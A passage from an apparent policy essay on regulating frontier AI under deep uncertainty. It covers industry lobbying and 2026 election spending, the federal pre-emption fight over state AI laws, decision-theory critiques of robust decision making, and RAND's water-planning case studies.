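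Anthropic has moved toward both lighter and stricter oversight. Its proposal for a transparency law was one of the two lightest of the nine frameworks that CSIS compared, and in February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause development. But it also helped to fund Public First, a rival network that supports candidates who want stricter rules. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry should coordinate its pace. These positions may be consistent, because a developer that refuses to stop alone can still want a law that would stop its competitors too. However, an analyst who used the dropped pledge to predict Anthropic's lobbying would probably have been wrong.

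Published totals for the two networks' spending differ because they count different things.

| Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than $63 million | Public First's spending on the 2026 midterm elections, by its own figures |
| At least $54 million | Leading the Future's spending on the same elections |
| $79 million | Spending by AI political committees on 68 House and Senate seats |

The first two figures come from NDTV Profit and add up to $117 million. The third comes from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). A count of congressional seats leaves out state races, such as the Florida governor's race, where Leading the Future spent over $2 million. That explains only a small part of the gap. The networks' totals may also include costs that can't be assigned to a seat.

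Voters elected 41 of the 48 congressional candidates whom Leading the Future backed and 10 of the 17 whom Public First backed. These success rates are weak evidence of the networks' influence, because many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats.

The two sides fought most directly in a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The Florida candidate won and then endorsed state AI rules that Leading the Future's donors opposed. As in the fight over the Waxman-Markey climate bill, spending did not reliably predict influence.

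Some of the donors seem to agree. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor Leading the Future had named, distanced himself from it in October and said he would not give again. The same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working. Over these three years, some of the best-informed people in the industry changed their minds about both the rules and the tactics, whereas the theory that rules survive by creating supporters assumes that companies know which rules help them and keep backing them.

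### The dispute over state laws

Pre-emption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. It can act as a ceiling, which stops states from requiring more of developers than the federal law does, or as a floor, which overrides only weaker state laws. A federal ceiling has nearly the same effect on a state oversight rule as repeal.

The first major attempt to block state AI laws was a ten-year ban in a large 2025 budget bill, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The administration then tried to limit these laws without Congress. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a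 statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws. Critics say neither a president nor an agency has this power.

In June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft of a Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models, but not those on the use of AI. Trahan's office wrote that the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier AI would be "federalized", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, the draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, hire licensed auditors and report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives were at immediate risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American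 Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists fines of up to $1 million a day.

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) points out that the federal duties to publish frameworks and undergo audits would also have ended after three years. If Congress then failed to act, these duties would lapse just as states regained the power to impose their own. State laws might become enforceable again, but only after three years without enforcement.

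Supporters of the draft argued that the federal government should set a national standard, and that state attorneys general would still help enforce it. The technology industry argues that conflicting state requirements are hardest on small businesses. Brad Carson, who heads a pro-regulation group and co-founded Public First, called pre-emption a "generational mistake" because it would turn a minimum standard into a maximum one. In a joint letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the clause in court against other state measures.

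Fiefia objected that three years is "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). At the two published growth rates, the tasks that AI can complete would become about 35 or 1,000 times as long over that period. But a state can respond only if its legislature acts in time, and most states have no frontier law.

The sponsors dropped the three-year limit when they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on developers for independent audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. The summary mentions no expiry date. The clause would therefore cover less than the one in the June draft but could last much longer. It targets exactly the three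 state laws in the table.

### What the 2026 elections changed

On 3 November 2026, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. They took at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). WilmerHale's lower figures, 256 to 169 and 55 to 44, come from an earlier stage of the count. In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Many of them may have been thinking of electricity bills rather than the testing of frontier models.

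Two weeks later, on 19 November, Trahan published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act that makes the federal rules a minimum rather than a maximum, so states could keep any law that protects the public more. The outline also adds disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. The election therefore led to a stricter proposal with weaker bipartisan support.

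Passing it will be hard. Opponents in the Senate can block most bills with a filibuster, which takes 60 votes to end, so 56 Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Trump, whose term runs until January 2029, could also veto it. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. If every member votes, that means 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives.

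In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the threat of a veto as an opening for a light-touch federal law. According to a post-election analysis by the National Law Review, Democrats also disagree among themselves about licensing, liability and taxes, and many proposals will probably stall until after the 2028 elections unless there is a major AI incident.

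The same obstacles protect state laws. A ceiling would now have to pass a Democratic House and Senate, so the National Law Review considers congressional pre-emption far less likely than before. California, New York and Illinois will probably keep setting the standard that large developers must meet. Democrats also hold 30 governorships, six more than before, which may help similar bills in other states. The election did not stop the Justice Department's task force or the Federal Trade Commission's proposal, and a court could still side with either.

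### Too few rules for a repeal rate

In three years, OpenAI, the White House and several large donors changed position on AI oversight, some of them more than once. These cases show that support can reverse within the life of an ordinary statute. But an analyst can't use them to estimate the yearly chance of repeal, which is needed to score a rule's durability.

By early December 2026, SB 53 had existed for about 14 months, the RAISE Act for 12 and SB 315 for six. None had been repealed in those 2.7 combined years, which at the 95 per cent confidence level is compatible with any yearly chance of repeal up to 67 per cent. The Biden order lasted 15 months, and that single case is compatible with a yearly chance of repeal from about 2 to 95 per cent.

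Even these ranges assume that the chance of repeal is the same every year and that repealing one rule doesn't affect the chance of repealing another. The Biden order was in little danger until the presidency changed hands, and then it ended within a day. One federal statute could override all three state laws. An analyst could therefore model repeal as more likely just after a change of government and include futures in which all the state laws are overridden at once.

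## Objections from decision theory

There is no usable repeal rate for AI rules, which seems a good reason to use methods that don't require probabilities. Some decision theorists reply that these methods still contain probabilities, or that people who really avoid using probabilities will make inconsistent choices. Others accept making decisions without probabilities but doubt that "acceptable in many futures" is the right standard.

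### Probabilities hidden in the count

An analyst who reports that a rule passes in 67 per cent of futures has given every future the same weight. Exactly one of those futures will happen, so equal weights work just like equal probabilities. But the analyst chose this method because the evidence didn't support any particular probabilities. The count therefore depends on the kind of assumption the analyst set out to avoid.

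The weights also depend on how the analyst describes the inputs. Suppose a testing rule works only if the length of tasks that AI can complete takes at least 6 months to double, and everyone agrees that the doubling time is between 3 and 12 months. One analyst spreads the futures evenly over doubling times. A second spreads them evenly over the same range expressed as one to four doublings a year. A third spreads them evenly on a logarithmic scale.

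| Futures spread evenly over | Faster than 6 months | Rule passes in |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling times, 3 to 12 months | 33% | 67% |
| Doublings per year, 1 to 4 | 67% | 33% |
| The logarithm of either | 50% | 50% |

If the legislature wants a rule that passes in most futures, the testing rule qualifies under the first analyst's assessment but not the second's. Both analysts have the same knowledge of AI, and neither has made a mistake. The two published growth rates don't resolve the disagreement, because seven months is above the six-month threshold and three and a half months is below it.

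Laplace's principle of insufficient reason would justify equal weights, but it doesn't specify which description of the possibilities to apply them to. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls the principle essentially arbitrary, since people who know nothing about the probabilities have no reason to think them equal. Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, trace the problem for robustness to a 1972 operations research article by Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta, who measured an initial decision's robustness by the share of acceptable long-run plans it leaves open. Rosenhead and his colleagues noted that this measure is the same as Laplace's rule if every acceptable outcome is worth 1 and every other outcome 0.

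The best reply is that analysts don't need to report the share at all. The testing rule fails when the doubling time is under six months, which is the same as more than two doublings a year. All three analysts would find that boundary, which is the kind scenario discovery looks for. This reply only partly succeeds, because PRIM's cuts also depend on how the analyst spread the futures. An analyst can repeat the search with different spreads and keep the boundaries that barely move. But a legislature that knows the boundary still has to judge how likely the real future is to fall on the side where the rule fails.

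In a more elaborate version, some analysts test a rule against many probability distributions and count those under which its expected result is acceptable. Savage objected to this too, because it still implies a definite probability. If an analyst considers every probability of fast growth from 0 to 100 per cent and gives each an equal chance of being correct, her overall probability of fast growth is the average, 50 per cent.

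Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reply to this objection. If the evidence is vague, the right state of belief may be vague too, in which case no single distribution in the set is correct. The share of distributions that favour a rule is then not the chance that the rule is best. They aren't sure how persuasive this reply is, partly because writers on these methods often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that correct ones exist. They also find the objection harder to answer when analysts count futures instead of distributions, as most RDM studies do, because one future must be the real one.

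### Whether a legislature can avoid probabilities

*Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) calls deep uncertainty an incoherent concept in practical policymaking. Phillips-Robins argues that a legislature can't refuse to choose, since doing nothing is also a choice, and that each choice is in effect a bet that the policy's benefits will exceed its costs. The economist Milton Friedman argued on similar grounds that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Phillips-Robins concludes that officials should state their probabilities and try to improve them.

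The Dutch book argument is meant to show that people who don't follow the laws of probability will lose money. Suppose a legislator pays 60 for a ticket that returns 100 if AI growth is fast, and 60 for a ticket that returns 100 if it is slow. She has paid 120 and will get back 100 either way. To avoid such losses, she has to keep her prices consistent, and the prices then behave like probabilities.

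The argument assumes that she will always take one side of a bet. Someone who thinks only that the chance of fast growth is between 30 and 50 per cent can refuse to pay more than 30 for the first ticket or to sell it for less than 50, and nobody can then guarantee that she loses money. Phillips-Robins accepts that people can turn down strange bets, but replies that officials have to choose some policy.

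A choice of policy does reveal something about the chooser's probabilities, but much less than a price does. In the example of the two legislators, a vote for licensing over reporting shows at most that the voter puts the chance of fast growth above 37.5 per cent, not whether she puts it at 40 or 90. A probability also isn't reliable just because someone can infer it from a choice. Sunstein observes that one could infer probabilities from the way his two Labradors respond to cars and strangers. He quotes the philosopher Jon Elster, who asked whether anyone would act on a political scientist's probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000. Phillips-Robins replies that weak estimates should be improved, but nobody can score an estimate of how a licensing law changes the chance of a catastrophe.

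Phillips-Robins acknowledges that expected values have their own problems when the stakes include extinction. He cites the judge Richard Posner's estimate that extinction would cost at least $600 trillion. A law with a one in a million chance of preventing it would then be worth $600 million, and a law with a one in ten million chance would be worth $60 million. No evidence about AI can distinguish between those two chances. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that, under certain assumptions about extreme climate outcomes, the expected loss is infinite, which would justify spending almost everything on prevention. Phillips-Robins therefore wants agencies to start with cost-benefit analysis and to add a plausible argument in words whenever the result depends on tiny chances of enormous losses.

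This makes his position closer to RDM than it first seems. Both require officials to explain which assumptions drive the result. Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) notes that decision science has no consensus method for uncertain catastrophes, so neither side can claim to represent settled theory.

### Plans that reverse as evidence arrives

In 1954 Savage listed conditions for consistent choice and proved that anyone who meets them acts as if maximising expected utility under a single set of probabilities. One condition, the sure-thing principle, is that if two options give the same result in some circumstances, those circumstances shouldn't affect the choice between them. If Savage's conditions define rationality, a method that does without probabilities and violates them is irrational.

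Daniel Ellsberg challenged the conditions in 1961 with a thought experiment. An urn holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow in an unknown ratio. Someone draws one ball, and each bet pays as follows.

| Bet | Black | Red | Yellow | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.33 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 |

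Ellsberg argued that a rational person may prefer bet 1 to bet 2 and bet 4 to bet 3, because the chances of winning bets 1 and 4 are known. No set of probabilities fits both preferences. Preferring bet 1 to bet 2 implies that black is more likely than red. Preferring bet 4 to bet 3 implies the opposite, because those two bets pay the same on yellow.

In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler provided a theory that allows these choices, called maxmin expected utility. The chooser keeps a set C of probability distributions, and the value of an option f is

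V(f) = the minimum, over every P in C, of the expected utility of f under P.

For the urn, C contains every distribution that gives black a probability of one third and splits the other two thirds between red and yellow. The last column of the table shows the resulting values, which rank bet 1 above bet 2 and bet 4 above bet 3. This rule applies Wald's worst-case criterion to probability distributions instead of futures.

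The economists Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, object that people who follow the theory can abandon their own plans when they learn something new. Suppose a player will get 10 if the ball is yellow. If it isn't, she will be told so and can then bet on black or red. Beforehand she plans to bet on red, because that gives her bet 4 (red or yellow). If she learns that the ball isn't yellow and updates each distribution in her set, the probability of black lies between one third and 1, and that of red between 0 and two thirds. Black has the better worst case, so she switches to black and ends up with bet 3 (black or yellow), which she had ranked lower.

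The same thing could happen with an oversight rule. Suppose a government knows that the first serious AI incident has a one in three chance of starting with a careless release. Otherwise it will start with a developer's internal use or the theft of a model, but the government doesn't know how likely each of these is. It pays for protection against theft and plans to add inspections of internal use, because together they are certain to cover two thirds of the risk. New evidence then rules out theft. The evidence doesn't favour careless release over internal use, yet a government that follows maxmin expected utility drops the inspections and licenses releases instead.

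Al-Najjar and Weinstein examine three ways to deal with such reversals and find an embarrassing result each time. Someone who doesn't foresee the switch may pay a small fee for a plan she later abandons, and end up with bet 3, which she could have had for free. Someone who does foresee it would, with these payoffs, pay up to 3.33 to avoid learning whether the ball is yellow. A third person commits to her original plan. If the payment on yellow costs 3, she buys it and later bets on red, but if it costs 4, she doesn't buy it and later bets on black. Her choice between red and black then depends on whether she has already spent the money, even though this doesn't affect the odds or what she could gain from either bet.

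Oversight rules with triggers are plans for responding to evidence. A legislature that writes the response into a statute avoids reversals, but it may later be following a plan that it would no longer choose.

One reply is to restrict the set of distributions. Halpern and Leung (2015) report in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* that a condition called rectangularity prevents reversals but often does not hold in practice. Under this condition, the set must include every combination of a forecast of what the chooser will learn and a forecast of what follows from it. For the urn, the set would have to allow any black share from one ninth to one, although everyone knows the share is one third.

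Halpern and Leung show that minimax regret can cause reversals too, especially if the chooser stops comparing her options with those she has already given up. They also note that updating each distribution separately can prevent learning altogether. Someone who knows only that a coin lands heads between 25 and 75 per cent of the time will have the same range for the next toss even after seeing 100 tosses. Halpern and Leung propose giving each distribution a weight that rises when the distribution fits the evidence. But these weights work much like probabilities of probabilities, so the problem of hidden probabilities returns.

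Counting the futures in which a rule passes a fixed threshold causes no reversals if the analyst only deletes futures as evidence rules them out, because the count is an expected value with equal probabilities. An analyst can therefore use this method to answer the objection of inconsistency, but only by conceding that it relies on hidden probabilities.

A better defence is that consistency isn't enough. A legislator who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01 per cent and one who puts it at 90 per cent can both satisfy all of Savage's conditions. In a later *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein concede that the standard approach doesn't explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them. A government that picks a number only to be consistent may therefore keep making the same mistake.

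Al-Najjar and Weinstein's explanation of the choices people make in Ellsberg's urn problem also supports the cautious side. They think people carry over a habit from ordinary life, where an opponent may have rigged unknown odds. They consider the habit a mistake when nobody can manipulate the urn, but rational when somebody can rig the odds. AI developers supply much of the evidence about their own models and have a stake in the result, so a regulator who is suspicious of unknown odds isn't making the mistake Al-Najjar and Weinstein describe.

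### Catastrophes on both sides

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) makes a strong case for acting without agreed probabilities. It argues that states have a duty under international law to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, even though scientists don't agree on its probability. It bases this duty on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of certainty doesn't justify delaying protection against serious and irreversible harm. One strict version of the principle is maximin, Wald's worst-case criterion.

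Critics of maximin point out that its recommendation depends on which extreme futures the analyst includes, and that any option can lead to a catastrophe if the list is long enough. In the example of the two legislators, licensing scores at least 40 and reporting at least 30, so maximin favors licensing. It still does if the analyst adds a future in which a terrorist uses AI to make a weapon, where licensing scores 20 and reporting 0. But if the analyst instead adds a natural pandemic in which licensing delays a model that would have helped stop the outbreak, licensing scores 0 and reporting 45, so maximin favors reporting.

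| Futures included | Worst score, licensing | Worst score, reporting | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and fast growth | 40 | 30 | Licensing |
| These and the weapon | 20 | 0 | Licensing |
| These and the pandemic | 0 | 30 | Reporting |
| All four | 0 | 0 | Tie |

Phillips-Robins makes this objection about AI in general, which might design cures for the worst diseases or destroy humanity. He adds that most policies reduce the chance of the worst outcome without eliminating it, so their worst cases are identical and maximin can't rank them. An analyst can leave out far-fetched futures, but deciding what is far-fetched requires a rough judgement of probability.

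Defenders can reply that extinction is permanent, whereas a useful model delayed two years by licensing can still arrive later, though people it could have saved may die in the meantime. This is a good reason to score the two futures differently, unless the licensing system lasts for decades or the pandemic itself threatens human survival.

Sunstein asks when regulators should use maximin. He starts with three conditions from the philosopher John Rawls: the chooser can't assign reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees, and finds the worst outcomes of the other options unacceptable. Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, illustrates them with a choice between two gambles. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the chances, you should take the second.

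Economists have objected that maximin requires infinite risk aversion, because it would reject a 99.9999 per cent chance of great wealth to avoid a tiny chance of disaster. Sunstein thinks this objection is wrong because it assumes probabilities that the chooser is supposed to lack. He takes more seriously the objection that Rawls's conditions make the advice trivial. Anyone would accept a negligible loss to avoid a catastrophe, but real precautions are expensive, and eliminating the worst cases from AI would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

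He therefore asks how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and what a regulator gives up to avoid it. Suppose a new technology would bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst. Maximin recommends a ban, but a country can easily bear a loss of $10 million. In Sunstein's view, maximin makes most sense if three things are true:

- The worst case under one option is much worse than under the other.
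- The possible gains from the two options don't differ hugely.
- Following maximin doesn't itself cause extremely large losses.

A regulator can often judge the size of gains and losses without knowing their probabilities, and if the range is limited, that may be enough to decide. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, it is worth adopting whatever the probabilities are. This doesn't work when the ranges of possible costs and benefits overlap, as they do for a strict AI licensing law.

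Sunstein's earlier article *Maximin* (2020) is more sceptical. It calls the rule generally a bad idea for regulation, but attractive in four situations: when the worst cases are very bad and fairly likely, when they are unlikely but so bad that their expected cost justifies action, when regulators cannot assign probabilities, and when extreme outcomes are more likely than usual. In the first two situations, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may lead to the same decision, so maximin adds little.

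Reporting duties easily meet the condition about losses but may not improve the worst case much. Licensing could improve it more, but whether licensing meets the other conditions depends on how much useful AI it would delay, which the parties dispute. A government also faces other threats. Sunstein imagines a society that spends so much on removing one potential catastrophe of unknown probability that it has nothing left for a very bad hazard with a 90 per cent chance of occurring.

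Despite these doubts, he concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He lists AI among the possible cases. He considers this a matter of judgement, because decision theory can't determine the answer in the hardest cases.

### Robust satisficing as a form of voting

RDM writers often recommend robust satisficing, which means choosing an option that does well enough across a wide range of futures. Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether this is a defensible standard of choice. It appeals mainly because a policy that is best under someone's best guess can be disastrous under other probabilities that the evidence also allows. They fault maxmin expected utility for also relying on a single distribution, the most pessimistic one, and ignoring how an option does under moderate ones.

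Mogensen and Thorstad don't think Herbert Simon's work justifies accepting any rule that performs well enough in enough futures, although writers on robust decision making often cite it. Simon's satisficing is a way to stop searching. Someone who sees options one at a time takes the first that is good enough. A legislature that compares several finished proposals has already done the search. If it accepts any rule that meets the standard, it could even choose one that does worse than another in every future. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest avoiding this by treating the standard as a necessary condition and comparing the rules that meet it on other grounds.

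They find a better justification for robust satisficing in voting theory, where they treat each probability distribution that fits the evidence as a voter. In a plurality election, each voter picks one favourite. This corresponds to Martin Starr's 1966 criterion, which selects the option that is best under the largest number of distributions. In approval voting, each voter supports every option they find acceptable, which corresponds to robust satisficing.

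The two legislators' scores show the difference. Treating each probability of fast growth from 0 to 100 per cent as a voter gives every probability equal weight. Licensing scores 40 if growth is slow and 80 if it is fast, while reporting scores 70 if growth is slow and 30 if it is fast. Suppose someone proposes a stricter form of licensing that scores 33 if growth is slow and 83 if it is fast.

| Rule | Best, without the stricter form | Best, with it | Expected score of at least 50 |
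|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | 37.5% | 37.5% | 50% |
| Licensing | 62.5% | 32.5% | 75% |
| Stricter licensing | – | 30% | 66% |

Licensing wins under approval voting whether or not the new proposal is included, but under plurality voting the proposal takes enough votes from licensing for reporting to win. Mogensen and Thorstad consider this vote-splitting an even greater problem for policy than for elections, because analysts can divide a policy into as many variants as they like, and when the voters are probability distributions, there is no tactical voting to limit the damage.

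Approval voting protects against vote-splitting only if the standard for an acceptable option stays fixed. RDM studies often define "good enough" as low regret, which changes when someone adds or removes an option, as the industry certifier did earlier. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore reject the regret standard and keep a fixed threshold. Lempert and colleagues had defended regret, arguing that decision makers want strategies that won't look foolish later. Mogensen and Thorstad give this concern less weight than protection against vote-splitting.

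They also argue that a catastrophe is bad in absolute terms. If the Earth became uninhabitable, people would call that a catastrophe even if no policy could have prevented it. In the earlier example with four futures, every oversight rule scores 40 or less if progress is fast and the industry is united, but none has a regret above 5. All the rules therefore do well in that future when judged by regret, but they all fail a fixed threshold of 50, which would give the legislature a reason to look for a better rule.

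The fixed-threshold version still has two problems. First, the vote counts depend on how the analyst measures the size of a group of voters, so the dispute over hidden probabilities also applies here. Second, approval voting may be better than plurality voting without being the best method. Other voting systems need no threshold, and Mogensen and Thorstad see this as the strongest obstacle to linking robustness with satisficing. In the table, a threshold of 75 would let stricter licensing win with 16 per cent, against 12.5 per cent for ordinary licensing. Mogensen and Thorstad draw no firm conclusion about whether robust satisficing is the right standard.

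### The defence that RDM only helps people deliberate

Many of these objections are weaker if RDM isn't a theory of rational choice. Lempert and three colleagues wrote in 2006 that RDM reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for decision makers to consider, rather than determining the best strategy. The philosopher Casey Helgeson similarly thinks such methods are mainly useful for framing a decision, which decision theorists tend to neglect because they concentrate on the final choice.

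In an RDM study from 2000, which Mogensen and Thorstad describe, David Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax with a combination of taxes and technology subsidies under 1,611 sets of assumptions. The better policy depended on how likely severe climate damage was and how likely the economy was to depart from textbook assumptions. The combination did better when both likelihoods were moderate or high. Readers willing to assign probabilities to these conditions can use the result to choose a policy. Other readers can still use it to see what the disagreement is about.

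But if RDM is only an aid and doesn't identify the best strategy, as this defence holds, a legislature can't justify licensing just by calling it the robust choice. The legislature still needs a reason to accept failure in some futures in return for success in others, and that reason has to come from a decision rule or from the legislators' own judgement. RDM also isn't neutral as an aid because, as Mogensen and Thorstad point out, selecting the information to present requires assumptions about what makes a good decision. For example, an analyst influences the debate by counting a rule as a failure when it scores below 50.

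The defence also makes the value of RDM an empirical question, because a theory of rational choice can rest on arguments about consistency, but an aid to deliberation is useful only if people decide better with it. Lempert and his colleagues accepted in 2006 that this needed testing. Mogensen and Thorstad wrote in 2020 that the methods were still too young to have a suitable track record, particularly for policies whose effects take decades to appear.

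## What these methods have achieved in use

Supporters of RDM and related methods claim that the methods change how people think about a problem, change what they decide, and lead to decisions that turn out better. For example, Lempert (2025), *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, presents RDM as a process that promotes learning and consensus, and aims for better decisions instead of better predictions. An experiment and some surveys support the claim about thinking. The evidence on decisions is mostly case histories, and hardly anyone has measured outcomes.

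### Effects on thinking

Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several goals and a lot of uncertainty. Participants explored a large set of options with a computer tool, which was based on scenarios for some people and on forecasts for others. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group chose robust strategies significantly more often, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

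This is good evidence that the way analysts present uncertainty affects choices, but it doesn't show that the scenario group chose better. If the worst futures are very unlikely, people who concentrate on them will pay for protection they don't need. A legislature might likewise move towards licensing AI models just because an analyst presented a vivid scenario of catastrophe.

RAND tried its methods with officials at the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplied water to about 800,000 people east of Los Angeles and expected perhaps 300,000 more by 2025. The agency's 2005 plan depended on recycling much more wastewater and refilling the groundwater, and it did not consider climate change. *Presenting Uncertainty About Climate Change to Water-Resource Managers* (Groves, Knopman and colleagues, 2008) documents workshops where RAND compared three ways of presenting this uncertainty to the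 agency. The results below come from Lempert's slides, *Long-Term Water Management Under Climate Uncertainty* (2008), and from interviews with water managers in *Embracing Uncertainty* (Raucher, Raucher and Kaatz, 2015).

| Approach | Result for the 2005 plan | Participants' view |
|---|---|---|
| Four scenarios | No shortages if the climate gets slightly warmer and wetter. If it gets hotter and drier, shortages in 19% of years, or 42% if the agency also misses its recycling and groundwater goals | Easiest to understand |
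| Probabilities | 7% chance of a shortage if the agency meets its goals | Rejected early, because they did not believe the probabilities |
| RDM with scenario discovery | Costs above $3.75 billion in 120 of 200 futures, with three conditions explaining 70% of those cases | Most useful for planning, but hard to explain |

The three conditions were a drier climate, a strong effect of climate change on imported water, and less rain soaking into the ground than expected. But when RAND widened the analysis to more than 2,000 futures, it could no longer find a small set of conditions behind the failures. That disappointed the agency, which wanted a short list of things to monitor.

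After the last workshop, 35 per cent of participants said the consequences of bad climate change seemed more serious than before, and 40 per cent thought bad outcomes for the agency were more likely. Three quarters had more confidence that the agency's planners could manage the effects, but nobody checked whether the planners deserved it. RAND ran both the workshops and the surveys, and this last survey had no comparison group, so some of the change may reflect a well-run meeting rather than the method.

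There is also little research on ordinary scenario planning, which uses a few written scenarios and no large model. By 1981, 38 per cent of the 1,000 largest American companies on *Fortune*'s list said they used it. Yet Phadnis (2017) found only three earlier experiments on whether it influences managers' judgement, all with students. Two of them measured its effect on people's confidence, with opposite results. So a planning method can become popular without much evidence that it works, and the number of agencies that have tried RDM is weak evidence of its value.

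### Effects on decisions

According to Lempert, the analysis helped the Inland Empire agency decide to invest more in water efficiency in the near term, and to monitor and adapt later. In the modelling, costs were high in 120 of 200 futures if the agency never changed its 2005 plan. Reviewing the plan every five years and adding measures whenever supplies fell too low cut that number to 30, and acting immediately reduced it further. A RAND brief calls the analysis very helpful to the agency.

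Raucher and colleagues give a less consistent account. They write that decision makers expanded and accelerated investments in recycled water and groundwater desalination because of the RDM results, but also that the additional analysis did not affect the final decision. They add that the agency chose scenario planning for future work because RDM was harder and more expensive. Richard Atwater, the agency's general manager at the time, wasn't sure whether support for the plan had grown because of the results or because a respected institution had led the discussions.

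The RAND and utility accounts don't name the same investments, so it would be unwise to cite this case as proof that RDM changes decisions. The Inland Empire Utilities Agency did remain interested in RAND's advice. Its *2019 IEUA Climate Change Action Plan* (2019) includes a RAND memorandum on options for climate resilience as an appendix.

RDM had a clearer use at the Metropolitan Water District of Southern California, a large water wholesaler. Metropolitan had adopted an adaptive plan in 2010 and needed to know what to monitor. Raucher and colleagues report that RDM gave it practical signposts, although some decision makers had worried that the approach was too complex. The largest threat to the plan was a loss of local water supplies. Climate change threatened the plan only in combination with other problems, such as unexpectedly high demand.

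California's Department of Water Resources used RDM for its statewide plan, combining 21 climate scenarios with low, medium and high changes in population and land use. It found that climate mattered most, so the method evidently doesn't single out the same factor every time. In both cases, RDM influenced what officials studied or monitored, but it's much less clear whether they built anything different.

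Bonjean Stanton and Roelich (2021), in *Decision making under deep uncertainties*, reviewed applications of RDM and four related methods to water, energy, transport, telecommunications and waste. They selected 37 case studies from 2,053 search results (including duplicates). They concluded that the methods are effective at developing plans for a range of deep uncertainties, but largely overlook how organisations and individuals make decisions. Even a plan that performs well across many futures is unlikely to be adopted if it conflicts with an organisation's budget process or aims.

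Published cases are also a favourable sample, since analysts have less reason to write up a project that the client abandoned. Even so, Schlumberger, Gold and colleagues, in *A review of tools and resources to support Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, describe practical uptake as limited. They catalogued 16 tools and 28 guides and other resources, with some bias towards water.

### Effects on outcomes

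Showing that RDM leads to better outcomes requires knowing what would have happened without it, which is easy in a computer simulation. Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, simulated a lake that fills with algae, and may never recover, if people discharge more than some unknown level of pollution into it. They compared three versions of robust decision making with a precautionary strategy and with the strategy that had the highest expected value. One version gave up some performance to depend less on assumptions, another looked for acceptable results across many futures, and the third kept options open.

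The three robust approaches picked similar strategies. Lempert and Collins concluded that robust strategies may be preferable to optimal ones if the uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough different options.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why both conditions matter. Suppose heavy discharge is worth 10 to the town if the lake survives and −50 if it doesn't, while moderate discharge is safe and worth 6. If heavy discharge has a 5 per cent chance of ruining the lake, its expected value is 7, which is better than moderate discharge. If the chance is 20 per cent, its expected value is −2. Choosing moderate discharge therefore loses the town 1 if the risk is 5 per cent and gains it 8 if the risk is 20 per cent. If the town knew the risk was 5 per cent, it would have no reason to be cautious. If it could choose only between heavy discharge and none, it could not be cautious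 without giving up discharge entirely.

The simulation supports a conditional claim about strategies. It does not show whether officials who use RDM find good strategies in practice, or whether a legislature's uncertainty about AI is deep enough for the result to apply.

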